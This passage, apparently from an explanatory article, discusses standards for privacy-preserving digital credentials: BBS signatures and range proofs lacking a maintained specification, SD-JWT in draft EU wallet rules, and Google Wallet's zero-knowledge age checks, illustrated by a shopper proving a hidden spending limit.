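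For range proofs, they point to the methods in the ARC and ACT drafts, neither of which now has a working group. The mathematics is still usable, but someone has to maintain a specification. Without one, Ana's bank can issue her a BBS credential but can't count on other companies' software to verify that her hidden limit covers €48.

Campbell reported that draft EU rules from February 2026 included the SD-JWT credential profile. SD-JWT, which is less private than BBS, could therefore reach wallet users first, even if the Commission adds BBS later.

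Google Wallet already uses Longfellow zero-knowledge proofs for age checks. But an age check proves one fixed statement about one credential, while Ana's order also needs a price comparison and a chain of grants.
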